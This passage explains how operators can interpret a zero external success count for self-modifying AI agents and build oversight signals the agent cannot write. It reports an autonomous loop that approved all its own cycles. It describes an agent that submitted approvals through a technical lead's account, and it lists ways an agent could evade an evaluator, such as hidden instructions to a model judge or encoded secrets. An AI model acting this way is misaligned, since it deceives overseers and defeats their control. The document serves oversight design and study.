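A broken channel is certain to produce 0 of 40, while a working one does so with probability 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.0148. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the channel is broken is now:

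0.10 × 1 ÷ (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.0148) ≈ 0.88

This result depends heavily on the assumed acceptance rate. If a working channel would accept only 2% of proposals, 40 refusals in a row would still happen 45% of the time, and the probability of a broken channel rises only to 20%. If the operator assumed a rate close to the 43% to 83% merge rates in the GitHub data, a fault would look almost certain, but those rates are probably too high for an unfamiliar bot.

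The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the channel works but the proposals are worthless. Suppose the operator gives that a 30% chance:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of 0 of 40 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The channel is broken | 10% | 1 | 24% |
| The channel works and the proposals are worthless | 30% | 1 | 73% |
| The channel works and maintainers accept 10% | 60% | 0.0148 | 2% |

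Considering one more explanation lowers the probability of a broken channel from 88% to 24%, although the evidence is the same.

Waiting for more decisions won't show whether the proposals are worthless or the channel is broken. Worthless proposals were three times as likely as a broken channel before the 40 refusals, and they still are. The ratio would be the same after 400 refusals, because both hypotheses predict zero every time. The count can separate them only if the operator sends something for which they predict different results.

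### Positive controls

A positive control is a known good case sent through the same channel to test whether the channel can register a success. Here it could be a fix that another project with the same bug already relies on. If the fix registers as a success, the channel works, and if it doesn't, that is evidence that the channel is broken.

Even a good patch may be refused, so a single failure doesn't prove that the channel is broken. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had previously merged. If a working channel accepts each control with that probability, and the decisions are independent, the probabilities in the last table change as follows:

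| Result of the controls | Channel broken | Channel works, proposals worthless |
|---|---|---|
| None sent | 24% | 73% |
| One sent, merged | 0% | 97% |
| One sent, not merged | 50% | 48% |
| Three sent, none merged | 91% | 9% |

One success is much more informative than one failure, since a completely broken channel can't produce any merges.

The control has to use the same account, format and queue as the agent's own proposals. In a project like crewAI, where reviewers favoured people over bots, a control from a human account could be accepted without showing whether the bot had any chance. The control should also be about as hard to review as the agent's usual work. If the maintainers merge a spelling correction, the operator still doesn't know whether they would spend an afternoon reviewing a fix for a serious bug.

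Someone other than the agent should choose the control patch, and its merge shouldn't count towards the agent's total. The patch should be useful in itself, because a volunteer will spend time on it. The operator can ask the project's lead for permission, but a reviewer who knows which patch is the control may treat it differently. One successful control doesn't show that the channel will keep working, since it could fail next month when a password expires.

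### Decisions that are still pending

Counting an open proposal as a rejection makes the upper bound too low, because the maintainers may still merge it. The operator can correct for this by using other contributors' proposals to estimate what share of eventual merges happen by the time a proposal reaches a given age.

Suppose 25 of the 40 proposals are three months old, by which time the project has usually made 80% of its eventual merges. The other 15 are a month old, by which time it has made only 20%. If p is the probability that a proposal will eventually be merged, an older one has had a chance of 0.8p so far and a newer one 0.2p. The bound is the solution to:

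(1 − 0.8p)²⁵ × (1 − 0.2p)¹⁵ = 0.05

This gives about 12%, compared with 7.2% if all 40 had received a final decision.

Leaving out the pending proposals can also mislead. A maintainer can close an obviously bad patch in a minute, while a good one may take days to test, so the first 12 decisions could all be refusals even if maintainers later accept several of the other 28 proposals. The 22% bound for 0 of 12 therefore applies only to proposals like those 12.

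But an operator can't attribute a zero count to delay indefinitely. In the GitHub data, half of the decisions on the agent Devin's pull requests came within nine hours. In a project where decisions come that quickly, a proposal nobody has touched for three months has more likely been forgotten than delayed.

### Outcomes that are rare

Some outcomes are so rare that their count can normally stay at zero for weeks. If a small business makes one sale a month on average and sales arrive independently, the chance of no sales in t months is e^(−t). That is 37% after one month, 14% after two and 5% after three. The operator therefore has to see three months without a sale before ruling out an average of one sale a month with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three again, with months in place of proposals, and *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) notes that the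 rule can also be derived this way.

Three months without a sale are harder to interpret when the agent modifies itself. If it changes itself every week, about 13 versions run in that time, and each has a 79% chance of making no sales in its week even if it is as good as any the business has had. The lack of sales is evidence against the series of versions as a whole, but it can't be used to identify which version was at fault.

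An operator cannot tell from a finite run of zeros whether an agent never succeeds or succeeds very rarely. If one proposal in 1,000 were good enough to merge, there would still be a 96% chance of seeing no merges in 40 decisions. The operator can treat the two cases alike for most purposes, but the difference would matter if the agent could easily make thousands of attempts.

### Too few good modifications, or too weak a test

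A loop can also stall at zero without any people involved, if its own acceptance rule rejects every modification. The agent may seldom generate a good modification, or the test may be too weak to confirm the good ones. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out which. An operator evaluates a sample of modifications, including rejected ones, on extra tasks that neither the agent nor the acceptance rule has used.

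If the extra evaluation shows that few of the modifications are good, the agent is the problem. If many are good but the acceptance rule passed hardly any, the test is the problem. If the results are too noisy to support either conclusion, the evaluation needs more modifications or more runs of each one.

#### The experiment

Cai and colleagues tried this on DS-1000, a collection of data science programming problems. The agent modified the program that solves the problems, but not the language model inside that program. It generated modifications in three ways and made 96 attempts with each.

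To meet the target, a modification had to gain at least 5 percentage points of overall success from problems the current version failed. The average change, in either direction, on the other problems also had to be at most 50 points. The original test used 48 problems and accepted a modification only if the results showed with statistical confidence that it met both conditions. The extra evaluation used 56 other problems and ran each three times.

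| How the agent generated modifications | Met the target in the extra evaluation | Accepted by the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37 of 96 | 2 |
| Revised after seeing its own runs, but not which answers were right | 25 of 96 | 0 |
| Revised after seeing which answers were right | 33 of 96 | 0 |

The extra evaluation suggests that the second and third methods produced useful modifications about as often as the first. An operator who looked only at acceptances would conclude that those two methods don't work.

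One rejected modification shows how this happened. In the extra evaluation, it succeeded in 89 of 168 runs, compared with 56 of 168 for the current version. In the original test, it had solved 7 of the 48 problems that the current version failed, an observed gain of 15 points, but the lower confidence limit on that gain was only 3.8 points, so the rule rejected it. The same formula required nine newly solved problems to demonstrate a gain of 5 points. The modification was effectively an accidental positive control, because it was good and the original test did not detect it.

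#### How much the experiment establishes

The 95 modifications that met the target shouldn't all be counted as missed improvements, because three runs per problem give a noisy measurement. When Cai and colleagues calculated stricter bounds for three promising candidates, only this one clearly met the target.

A modification could also meet the target while making the agent worse overall. In this candidate's group of problems, it could gain 5 points on problems the current version failed, lose up to 15 on problems that version had solved, and still pass. The experiment shows that the test missed at least one real improvement, but not how many others it missed.

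Cai and colleagues also warn against the common method of estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. Resampling 96 rejections always gives 96 rejections, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The zero-count formula gives an upper bound of 3.1% on the acceptance rate, but it assumes the attempts were independent. They came in groups of four and shared test problems, so the real bound should be higher.

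The library's operator could use this method by paying outside engineers to run and review a random sample of the 40 patches. If most of them work, the channel is probably at fault, or the maintainers don't want that kind of change. If none work, the agent needs attention first. This audit tests the proposals, so it complements a positive control, which tests the channel.

### Comparing versions and refuting claims

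A count that stays at zero can't be used to rank versions of an agent, because they all tie. An acceptance rule based on that count will accept every change if it allows ties and reject every change if it requires a higher count.

Upper bounds are a poor way to break the tie because they mostly reflect exposure. A version with 0 of 30 has a bound of 9.5%, and a version with 0 of 10 has a bound of 26%. A loop that used the bound as a score would rank the second version higher only because fewer people had judged its work. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* likewise finds the rule of three difficult to use for comparing medical interventions.

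Splitting the data makes the bounds weaker still. If the 40 decisions were spread equally over four versions, each version would have 0 of 10 and a bound of 26%. For 95% confidence in all four bounds at once, the operator would have to divide the 5% error rate by four, which raises each bound to 35%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes this correction as simple and robust but conservative.

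A zero can still refute a claim that the agent has reached a particular standard. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* describes the same approach in animal research, where it is known as a zero-acceptance experiment. If researchers want to show that fewer than 1% of vaccinated mice become infected, they choose a number of mice in advance and require that none of them do. The same arithmetic gives the number of refusals needed to reject a claimed acceptance rate at the 5% level:

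| Claimed acceptance rate | Consecutive refusals needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Suppose the agent reports, because its own test results have improved, that maintainers would now accept one in five of its proposals. If they have refused all 40 of the proposals they have decided on from that version, the claim is almost certainly false, because the chance of that result if it were true is about 1 in 7,500. With only 12 decisions, all refusals, the chance is 7%, which isn't quite low enough to reject the claim. In either case, the refusals are evidence against the patches only if a positive control has shown that the maintainers would accept good ones from the agent.

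A claim of relative progress is much harder to refute. If the agent reports that it has become twice as good, its acceptance rate may have risen from 1% to 2%. Forty refusals in a row would still happen 45% of the time, compared with 67% before the improvement.

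## Three projects whose outside count stayed at zero

An AI-run web service, the program-repair bot Repairnator and Facebook's bug-finding tool Infer each had an external count that stayed at or near zero while their internal measures indicated success. The causes differed, and only the web service had an agent judging its own work in a loop. Repairnator and Infer didn't modify themselves, but they show how developers respond to a machine's proposals.

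### A web service that approved all its own work

Besides their simulated sign-up experiment, Park and Choi describe a real consumer web service that they don't name. An autonomous loop, in which one agent directed others, ran the service for about six weeks and 61 cycles. Outside records of arrivals, web traffic, sign-ups, payments and search-engine indexing all stayed at zero or flat.

Meanwhile, the loop evaluated 57 of its cycles and accepted all of them. Its rule was to accept a cycle that produced a new analytical frame, roughly a new way of looking at the problem, which a language model can always produce. The loop even detected that the service was stagnating, but because the rule rewarded analysis, an analysis of the stagnation could also count as progress.

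The outside records depended on one another. People can't find a page through a search engine that hasn't indexed it, and they can't sign up or pay if they never arrive. If hardly anyone arrived, the lack of payments is almost no evidence of whether the product was worth buying.

#### The new rule

Park and Choi report that the service then adopted a rule based on outside results:

1. Each cycle begins by reading the record of arrivals and counting the days since the numbers last moved.
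2. If that count passes a threshold, the loop enters a restricted mode.
3. In restricted mode, a cycle can pass in only three ways. It can launch a real means of attracting users, improve the product in a way that holds up against user profiles from outside the project, or pass a yes-or-no decision upwards, presumably to a person.
4. A separate process checks the outside records. If they show zero and the cycle offers no valid evidence of progress, such as a saved code change or a live web address, the process writes a rejection to a file.
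5. The next cycle has to read that file before it does anything else.

The day counter makes it harder for the agent to overlook a long period without visitors. If the last visitor arrived on 3 March, the counter reads 17 on 20 March, whatever the agent has written in the meantime. Park and Choi don't give the threshold, which should depend on how often visitors normally arrive. A six-day threshold might suit a site that averages one visitor every two days, but on a site that averages one a month, it would keep the loop in restricted mode most of the time. The agent could also reset the counter by visiting the site itself, unless the record leaves out its visits.

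An agent that starts each session with a fresh context might repeat a failed approach unless it is forced to read past rejections.

#### What changed afterwards

In the cycles immediately after the change, the agent moved from writing analysis to shipping work. This shows that the agent responded to the new rule, which rewarded shipping, but it doesn't show a change in customer behaviour. Park and Choi report no recovery in arrivals, sign-ups or payments.

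The rule also has a gap, because the agent can write a code change itself. Outside restricted mode, it could save a trivial edit to keep a cycle with no arrivals from being rejected. Even in restricted mode, launching something to attract users counts whether or not it attracts any.

This is one uncontrolled case, reported by people who advocate the remedy, and nobody else can check it because the service is anonymous. The service changed what the rule rewarded and who enforced it at the same time, so the case can't show which change mattered. Park and Choi say it can't establish causality and present it only as motivation for their experiment.

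### Repairnator's year without a merge

Repairnator monitored open-source Java projects for failing tests and tried to write a fix before a human developer did. It used older program-repair methods rather than language models. In *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator*, Monperrus, Urli and colleagues (2018) counted a patch as a success only if it came before the human fix and a developer merged it.

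After a one-month pilot, they ran the bot in two phases they called expeditions. *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli, Yu and colleagues, 2018) gives the figures for the first, and *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) gives those for the second.

| | First expedition, February to December 2017 | Second expedition, January to June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
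| Test failures examined | 11,523 | 6,173 |
| Failures the bot could reproduce | 3,551 | Not reported |
| Patches | At least one for each of 15 failures | 102 |
| Patches proposed to developers | 0 | 12 |
| Patches merged | 0 | 5 |

In the first expedition, the bot didn't get to attempt a repair in most cases. It couldn't compile the project in 37% of all cases, and in another 18% the tests that had failed on the project's server didn't fail on the bot's machine.

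The internal measure was whether a patch made the failing tests pass. By that measure, the bot had repaired 15 failures. It had written more than 1,300 patches for them, because it could produce hundreds of variants for one bug. A member of the team checked the patches before anything went to a developer, and Urli and colleagues judged every one to be overfitted, meaning that it passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. One patch replaced a check for a missing value with a condition that was always true, so the function stopped at that point whether or not the value was missing.

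A second cause, according to Monperrus and colleagues, was that some patches arrived after a developer had already fixed the problem. The bot ran only every four hours, so a failure waited two hours on average before the bot started on it.

No developer saw any of the patches, so the evidence that they were bad comes from the team's own check. That check also spared volunteers from having to reject them.

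#### Five merges from twelve proposals

In the second expedition, the Repairnator bot monitored test results as they came in, and its first success took less than two hours. A project's test run began at 12:28 pm on 12 January 2018 and failed two minutes later. The bot detected the failure at 1:08 and had a patch by 1:18. A team member approved it at 1:35, and the developer merged it at 2:10. The search for a patch took only 10 of the 102 minutes, so a faster repair program would have saved little time.

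Developers merged four more patches by the end of June, bringing the acceptance rate to 5 out of 12, or 42%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 72%. That rate depends on the team's screening, because the team proposed only 12 of the 102 patches. If it had proposed all 102 and developers had merged the same five, the rate would have been 5%.

Monperrus and colleagues say that the other seven proposals failed because the owner either never replied or asked for further changes, which the bot couldn't make. A request for changes at least means that the owner read the patch and wanted a better one.

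It is unclear how much of the improvement came from speed, because the bot also moved from a fixed list of popular projects to the general stream of test results. Three of the five merged proposals were numbered 1, 2 and 3 in their repositories. GitHub numbers proposals in order, so these were probably small or quiet projects, whose owners may be more willing to accept help.

Even after its first success, the bot sometimes went a long time without a merge. The second merge came 70 days after the first. An operator who started counting on 13 January would have seen no merges for ten weeks, even though the bot had just succeeded.

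#### A false name

The researchers sent the patches under the name of Luc Esape, an invented junior developer with a profile picture, because earlier research had found that people trust the same contribution less when it comes from a bot. They later disclosed his identity on each proposal.

The five merges therefore measure how developers treat a patch that they believe a person wrote, and don't show whether they would treat an openly labelled bot the same way. The false name also misled one project into asking Luc to sign a contributor agreement, and the researchers realised they didn't know who could take legal responsibility for a bot's work. An operator who used a false name to get a library agent's merge count above zero would be tampering with the maintainers' judgement.

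### Infer and the near-zero fix rate

Infer is a static analyser, which looks for bugs in code without running it. Facebook's developers decide whether to act on its reports, and the external count is the fix rate, the share of reported problems they resolve.

At first, Infer ran every night on all of Facebook's Android code and produced a list of problems. The team reviewed the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms. The published accounts don't say how long this lasted.

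The team then had Infer comment on new code while developers were reviewing it. O'Hearn reports in *Formal Reasoning* a fix rate of 0% for the nightly reports and 70% for the same analysis during code review. His slides, *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, date this to 2014. When Facebook released Infer's code to the public in 2015, it put the recent fix rate at around 80%.

Developers gave two explanations. A report about old code forced them to drop their current task and recall code they might not have touched for months, whereas during review they already had the code in mind. The nightly reports also often went to the wrong person, since whoever wrote the code might have changed teams or left.

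These explanations make sense, but comparing the two fix rates doesn't isolate the effect of delivery, because the reports themselves were different. During review, Infer normally reported only problems that the new code had introduced. The nightly list covered code that had already survived testing and use, so its remaining bugs were probably less urgent. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar difference. In a survey, Google developers considered 74% of the problems flagged while they were building code to be real, but only 21% of those found in code already checked in.

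The fix rate may also overstate the number of bugs fixed. During review, a report counts as resolved when the developer changes the code so that the warning disappears. Some developers may do that to get rid of the warning, even when they doubt the bug is real.

### Choosing a response

| Project | Likely cause of the zero | What the team changed | Outside result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web service | The acceptance rule rewarded analysis | The rule and who enforced it | Not reported |
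| Repairnator | Weak or late patches, which the team held back | Monitoring speed and the choice of projects | 5 merges from 12 proposals |
| Infer | Reports that reached developers at the wrong time | Where and when reports appeared, and which code they covered | About 70% fixed |

All three projects carried on after changing something. This doesn't mean that most projects with a long run at zero recover, because researchers are more likely to write up a project that recovered than one they abandoned.

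#### Repairing the channel or changing the proposals

Moving reports into code review isn't always enough. Google had already tried this with FindBugs, another static analyser. In 2006, it ran FindBugs every night and listed the results on a web page, which developers rarely used. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week working through the warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 44% and fixed 16%. Getting people to look at the warnings led to some fixes, but many real bugs weren't important enough to fix.

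Google then put FindBugs warnings into code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. It dropped them in 2011 when it replaced its review tool, partly because developers had lost confidence in the results. Sadowski and colleagues attribute the loss of confidence to "effective false positives", their term for warnings that developers don't act on, even when the bug is real. Google's later system for code review limited such warnings to 10% and required each warning to be easy to understand and fix. The system succeeded, and developers asked for more checks.

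Google's experience suggests that an operator should repair the channel first if people aren't seeing the proposals, and change the proposals if people see them and still don't act.

Screening can improve the proposals that people see without improving the agent. If someone screened the library agent's 40 proposals as strictly as Repairnator's team screened its patches, only about five would go forward. The maintainers would have much less to read and would be more likely to give each proposal proper attention. The operator should still record all 40, because otherwise the screener's work would look like progress by the agent.

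#### Stopping

Stopping makes sense when a positive control has shown that the channel works and people have considered the agent's best proposals but still don't want them. By January 2018, FindBugs survived at Google only as a command-line tool that few engineers used. Google was still finding bugs automatically, but with other tools. Likewise, the library's operator could stop filing proposals there and try the agent on a project whose maintainers want its kind of help.

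Stopping a project because its outside count is zero is harder to justify when no outsiders have seen its work. Developers had rejected none of Repairnator's patches in 2017, so that year's zero was a reason to improve the bot but did not show that developers would never accept its work.

#### Replacing the measure

An operator can also replace the count that is stuck at zero with another one. This can be reasonable, but it is the easiest way to hide a failure. Each of these projects had an internal result that would have looked like success: 57 accepted cycles, 15 repaired test failures, or a long list of mostly real bugs.

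Medical researchers face a similar choice when a trial's endpoint, the outcome it uses to judge a treatment, turns out to be poor. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed*, explains that researchers choose endpoints in advance because choosing them later can introduce bias and allow manipulation. He accepts that new information, such as results from other trials, can justify a change. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* defines a change as externally driven if no data from the trial influenced the decision.

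A count stuck at zero can't meet that condition, since the zero is what prompts the change. A weaker safeguard is to keep the original measure when adding a new one, as the CAPRICORN trial did. The trial tested a heart drug in patients who had survived a heart attack, and its original endpoint was death from any cause. Deaths were rarer than expected, so the trial would have been too small to give a clear answer. Its steering committee kept the original endpoint and added a broader one that also counted hospital admissions for heart problems. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* reports that the committee split the trial's 5% false-alarm allowance, with 4.5% for the new endpoint and 0.5% for the old one.

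*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* quotes the trial's explanation as an example of how to report such a change. According to that explanation, the problem emerged in a masked analysis, which hides which patients received which treatment. The low number of deaths was therefore a reason to change the endpoint, but it didn't show which endpoint would favour the drug. By contrast, researchers in a leukaemia trial changed the endpoint afterwards because one treatment group had a low response rate, which they could know only by looking at the results for each treatment.

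Changing a trial's endpoint can look suspicious even when the trial's rules allow it, if nobody outside the trial knew those rules. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* criticises a heart trial that expanded its endpoint from two kinds of event to five, 11 months before the trial was expected to end. The trial's 2012 protocol allowed an independent panel to change the endpoint if events were rare, but the full protocol did not become public until a month after the change. The critics would have preferred a longer follow-up and cite evidence that late changes often appear to favour the treatment under test.

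Replacing a self-modifying system's outside count is justified if the count couldn't have risen in the time available, however good the work was. One example is the number of merged patches in a library that accepts only two outside proposals a year. Someone other than the system should choose the new measure before seeing the system's score on it, and should keep reporting the old count alongside it. The new measure should also be at least as close to the operator's goal as the old one. In that library, a maintainer's blind rating of each patch could replace the merge count, but the number of patches filed could not.

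Replacing a measure hides failure when the operator looks through several others and picks one that has risen. Suppose the library agent hasn't improved, and its operator checks ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of falsely showing an improvement. There is about a 40% chance that at least one will do so.

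## How to build a signal the system cannot write

Someone who can't edit the stored merge count may still be able to change which merges it includes, how many proposals the operator divides it by, or what the weekly report prints. A design should therefore start by listing everything that determines the reported number and who can change each part.

Suppose the library agent's operator starts again after the first 40 proposals. The new measure is the share of the proposals maintainers decide on that they merge. A small program separate from the agent, called the collector, reads the decisions from GitHub and records them.

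### Eight parts of one number

| Part | In the library case | Who could change it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A maintainer merges or rejects a proposal | Anyone with permission to merge | A protected branch, and no merge permission for the agent |
| Identity | The account that made the decision | Anyone who can use a maintainer's login | A separate account for the agent, and signed approvals |
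| Log | The collector's record of decisions | Anyone who can edit the file | An append-only log with chained hashes |
| Query | The script that counts the entries | Anyone who can edit the script | A repository the agent can't open |
| Definition | Whether a fix that a maintainer copies by hand counts as a merge | The operator, after seeing the results | A dated definition that the maintainers also hold |
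| Denominator | Proposals that a person decided on | The agent, by choosing easy work | A list of eligible bugs, which the maintainers write |
| Time window | The first and last day | The operator, by waiting for a good week | Dates fixed in advance |
| Display | The weekly report | The agent, if it writes the report | The collector publishes the figure itself |

The third column should list everyone who holds the necessary passwords, whatever their job. If the agent runs on the operator's laptop and can use the logins stored there, it can do anything the operator can. At Manji's startup, an agent submitted approvals through the technical lead's account in this way.

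The operator also has a reason to want a good result and controls the definition and the dates. Emailing both to the maintainers before the first proposal would make any later change visible.

### Accounts and permissions

The restrictions on GitHub's Copilot cloud agent are a useful model for self-modifying systems, although the agent doesn't modify itself. It has its own identity and can push code to only one branch, a separate line of work within a project. It can't approve or merge pull requests, and the person who requested the work can't approve the resulting pull request.

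That last rule can produce a zero. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the project requires approvals, another reviewer must approve the change. If one of two maintainers asks Copilot for a fix and the other is away for a month, nobody can merge the fix that month, however good it is. The library agent avoids this problem because its operator, who isn't a maintainer, starts its work.

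A project can also protect its main branch so that it accepts changes only under set conditions. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a project can require a review before each merge, approval from the owner of particular files, and approval of the latest edit by someone other than its author. It can also cancel an approval if the proposal later changes. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* explains that an attacker could otherwise get harmless code approved and add dangerous code just before the merge.

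Some of the defaults leave gaps:

- Administrators can bypass the rules unless the project turns on a setting that stops them.
- Anyone with write permission can mark an automated check as passed, unless the project accepts that check from only one named app.
- A check that the system skips satisfies the requirement.
- Anyone with write permission can dismiss an unavailable reviewer's request for changes, unless the project restricts this.

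An agent with ordinary write permission might therefore pass its own tests and remove a maintainer's objection without changing the merge count. The simplest solution is to give it no write permission to the library and have it file proposals from its own copy of the code. The maintainers own the repository, so the operator has to ask them which settings they use.

GitHub can require a cryptographic signature on each commit, but its branch settings have no equivalent for approvals. The maintainers could add one by signing each decision with a key on a physical device that works only when someone touches it. The signature should cover the proposal number, the exact patch, the decision and the date. An agent with a maintainer's password could still click "approve", but the collector wouldn't count the unsigned approval.

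The collector needs permission only to read decisions and add entries to its log. Park and Choi set up their outside evaluator similarly. It shared with the agent only a single folder containing the agent's web page, which the evaluator could read but not change.

### A log in which edits show

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Microsoft's *Ledger overview* describes database tables that work this way. Whoever runs the machine may still be able to alter the underlying file, so the log should also make any edit visible.

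Chained hashes do this. A hash function turns a piece of text into a short code, and even a small change to the text gives a different code. Each entry's code depends on the previous entry's code as well as its own content. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same code. A toy version is easy to check by hand. It writes each decision as the proposal number followed by 0 for a rejection or 1 for a merge, and then calculates:

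code = remainder of (7 × previous code + decision) ÷ 997

With a starting code of 100, the first three entries are:

| Entry | Decision | Written as | 7 × previous code + decision | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposal 41 rejected | 410 | 1,110 | 113 |
| 2 | Proposal 42 rejected | 420 | 1,211 | 214 |
| 3 | Proposal 43 rejected | 430 | 1,928 | 931 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to a merge, so that 420 becomes 421. Its code should now be 215, but the log still has 214. If the editor corrects that too, entry 3 should have the code 938 instead of 931. If the editor also corrects entry 3, the whole log is consistent again. To catch this, somebody else needs a copy of the latest code. A maintainer who received 931 by email would see 938 in the log and know it had changed. The maintainer could also use the copy to detect that someone had deleted entry 3, even though the two remaining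 entries would still be consistent.

*Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a working version. CloudTrail records activity in a customer's account. Every hour, it lists the hashes of its recent log files in a digest and signs the digest with a private key. According to AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*, the signature covers the digest's end time, storage location and hash, and the previous digest's signature. Someone who edits the logs without the private key therefore can't rebuild the chain of signed digests. AWS also provides a tool that checks the digests backwards and reports any period it can't verify.

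CloudTrail's records can also confirm that it delivered no log files during a given period. The operator of a system stuck at zero needs similar assurance, because an empty log could mean that nothing happened, that the collector crashed or that someone deleted the entries. The library's collector should therefore write an entry every day, even if only to record that nobody made a decision.

Chained hashes reveal later edits but can't show that an entry was true when the collector wrote it. A false merge record would still pass the hash check, so someone should compare the log with GitHub's own records every month. Someone also has to run the hash check, because turning on CloudTrail's signatures doesn't validate the logs. Crosby and Wallach, computer scientists at Rice University who studied logs kept by an untrusted party, also rely on auditors to challenge whoever keeps the log. Their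 proposed tree structure makes checking large logs much faster, but a simple chain is enough for a few dozen decisions.

Park and Choi also recommend append-only records, so that an agent can't rewrite past zeros as progress. They say their experiments didn't test this recommendation.

### Testing the isolation

Operators need to test the agent's isolation directly, because a settings page shows only what should be impossible. Before each run, Park and Choi placed a secret string on the simulator's machine and required that the trusted program running the experiment could fetch it, that a request from the agent's side failed even with the machine's exact address, and that the agent could not read the simulator's records through its own file system. In every cycle, the program then searched the agent's output and files for the string and would have stopped the experiment if it had found it,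 but the string never appeared.

The test proves little without the first result, which is easy to leave out. If the simulator's machine had been switched off, the agent would have failed to fetch the string even if nothing had blocked the connection.

The library's operator can put a random string in the collector's private files and run the same test. But this tests only whether the agent can read them, and write access matters more. A fixed script should therefore use the agent's own account and passwords to attempt everything the agent shouldn't be able to do:

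1. Approve and merge a proposal.
2. Dismiss a reviewer's objection.
3. Add an entry to the log and change an old one.
4. Edit the counting script.

Every forbidden action the script attempts should fail, and each permitted action should succeed from the account allowed to do it. The operator can run the script on a copy of the repository with the same settings, so the maintainers don't receive fake proposals. A script is better than asking the agent to try, because a failed attempt by the agent may only mean that it didn't try hard enough. The operator should repeat the test whenever a new version takes over, since the new version may have gained tools or passwords.

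Park and Choi list some gaps in their own check. An agent could place a link in the shared folder that leads the evaluator to a different file. It could hide instructions to a model judge inside the files it writes. If it receives scores over a long enough period, it could work out what the evaluator rewards. Searching for the exact string would also miss a secret the agent had encoded.

### Rules for the people who decide

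The maintainers have to read what the agent writes, so the operator can't isolate them from it. The rules have to limit how the agent can influence them instead. No experiment has tested the following rules together, and the specific numbers are based on judgement.

Reviewers should be independent of the operator. They shouldn't work for the operator, and their pay or reputation shouldn't depend on the agent's results.

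A weekly cap on proposals should match the time reviewers have. If the two maintainers can spare an hour a week between them and a careful review takes 30 minutes, the cap is two. A tighter cap may raise the acceptance rate simply because the agent files only its best work, so the operator should keep the cap constant when comparing versions.

Rejecting a proposal should take no more effort than accepting it. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve the proposal or leave it open. Maintainers could have three buttons: "merge", "reject" and "not reviewed", with comments optional. The third button keeps unread proposals out of the denominator of the acceptance rate.

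A second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision should examine every merge and a random fifth of the rejections. For 32 rejections, that means reviewing about six. If the maintainers were wrong about 30% of the rejections, there would be an 88% chance that the six included at least one mistake. A single disagreement doesn't prove carelessness, though, because careful reviewers also disagree.

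The agent should make its case only on the proposal's public page, from one account and in no more than 100 words, and reply only when a maintainer asks it a question. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains that Copilot similarly responds to comments on a pull request only when someone with write access mentions it by name, so reviewers can discuss its work without triggering it. The word limit has some indirect support from the persuasion experiments, in which the AI's advantage seemed to come from how much it wrote. If the agent contacts a maintainer anywhere else, the operator should pause it and exclude the proposal from the count.

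### What the agent learns from the count

Merge results can't be hidden as completely as the test for game-playing programs, because the agent sees what happens to its own proposals. But the operator can separate the agent that files patches from the process that edits the agent's instructions. The agent may read a maintainer's comments to revise a patch, but the editing process should receive neither the comments nor the running count of merges. It also has to run without internet access, because the proposals are public.

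This sacrifices useful feedback, although the verdict-only trials in the sign-up experiment are weak evidence that the loss is small.

The operator should check the count only once, at the end of a fixed period in which a single frozen version files every proposal. One result gives the editing process much less information for tailoring the agent than 32 separate results would. Freezing the version also lets the operator know which version produced the result.

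Meanwhile, new candidates can compete on a sealed test made from old bugs. The test selects the next version, and merges audit it once it starts filing. Cai and colleagues, whose earlier experiment diagnosed stalled loops, provide a rule for this test that also protects tasks the agent already does well. Let Z be the share of tasks the incumbent fails. Let λ be the minimum that better results on those tasks must add to the overall average score, and δ the largest average change allowed on the others. In the worst case, every change on the other tasks is a loss, so:

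overall gain ≥ λ − (1 − Z) × δ

If the agent fails on 40% of the old bugs and the operator allows an average change of 5 percentage points on the other 60%, λ must exceed 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. The operator also has to add a margin for measurement error, fix the thresholds before seeing any results, and collect fresh reference data after accepting a candidate.

#### A second measure

The outside evaluator in the sign-up experiment counted only sign-ups, so it rewarded removing an email check. Park and Choi suggest adjusting such a count for quality or using several signals. In the library case, the maintainers' list of eligible bugs already keeps out unwanted spelling corrections. A suitable second measure is the number of faults users report in the agent's merged code within 90 days. The maintainers would attribute and record these faults. The agent should not see this number, and its acceptance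 rule should not use it. If merges and faults both rise, a person should investigate before the agent files anything else.

### Deciding in advance what a zero will mean

Before the agent files anything, the operator should send up to three fixes already known to be good through its account. If the maintainers merge none of them, the operator should investigate the channel before using up months of reviewers' time.

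Suppose the agent is worth running only if maintainers accept at least 10% of its proposals. Twenty-nine refusals in a row would rule that out at the 5% level. The operator plans 32 proposals, two a week for 16 weeks, and allows another four weeks for late decisions. The test therefore ends on day 140, and the operator commits to these actions:

| Result on day 140 | Action |
|---|---|
| No merges and fewer than 29 decisions | Stop filing, find out why people didn't decide, and don't treat the 10% claim as tested |
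| No merges and at least 29 decisions | Send the known good fixes again |
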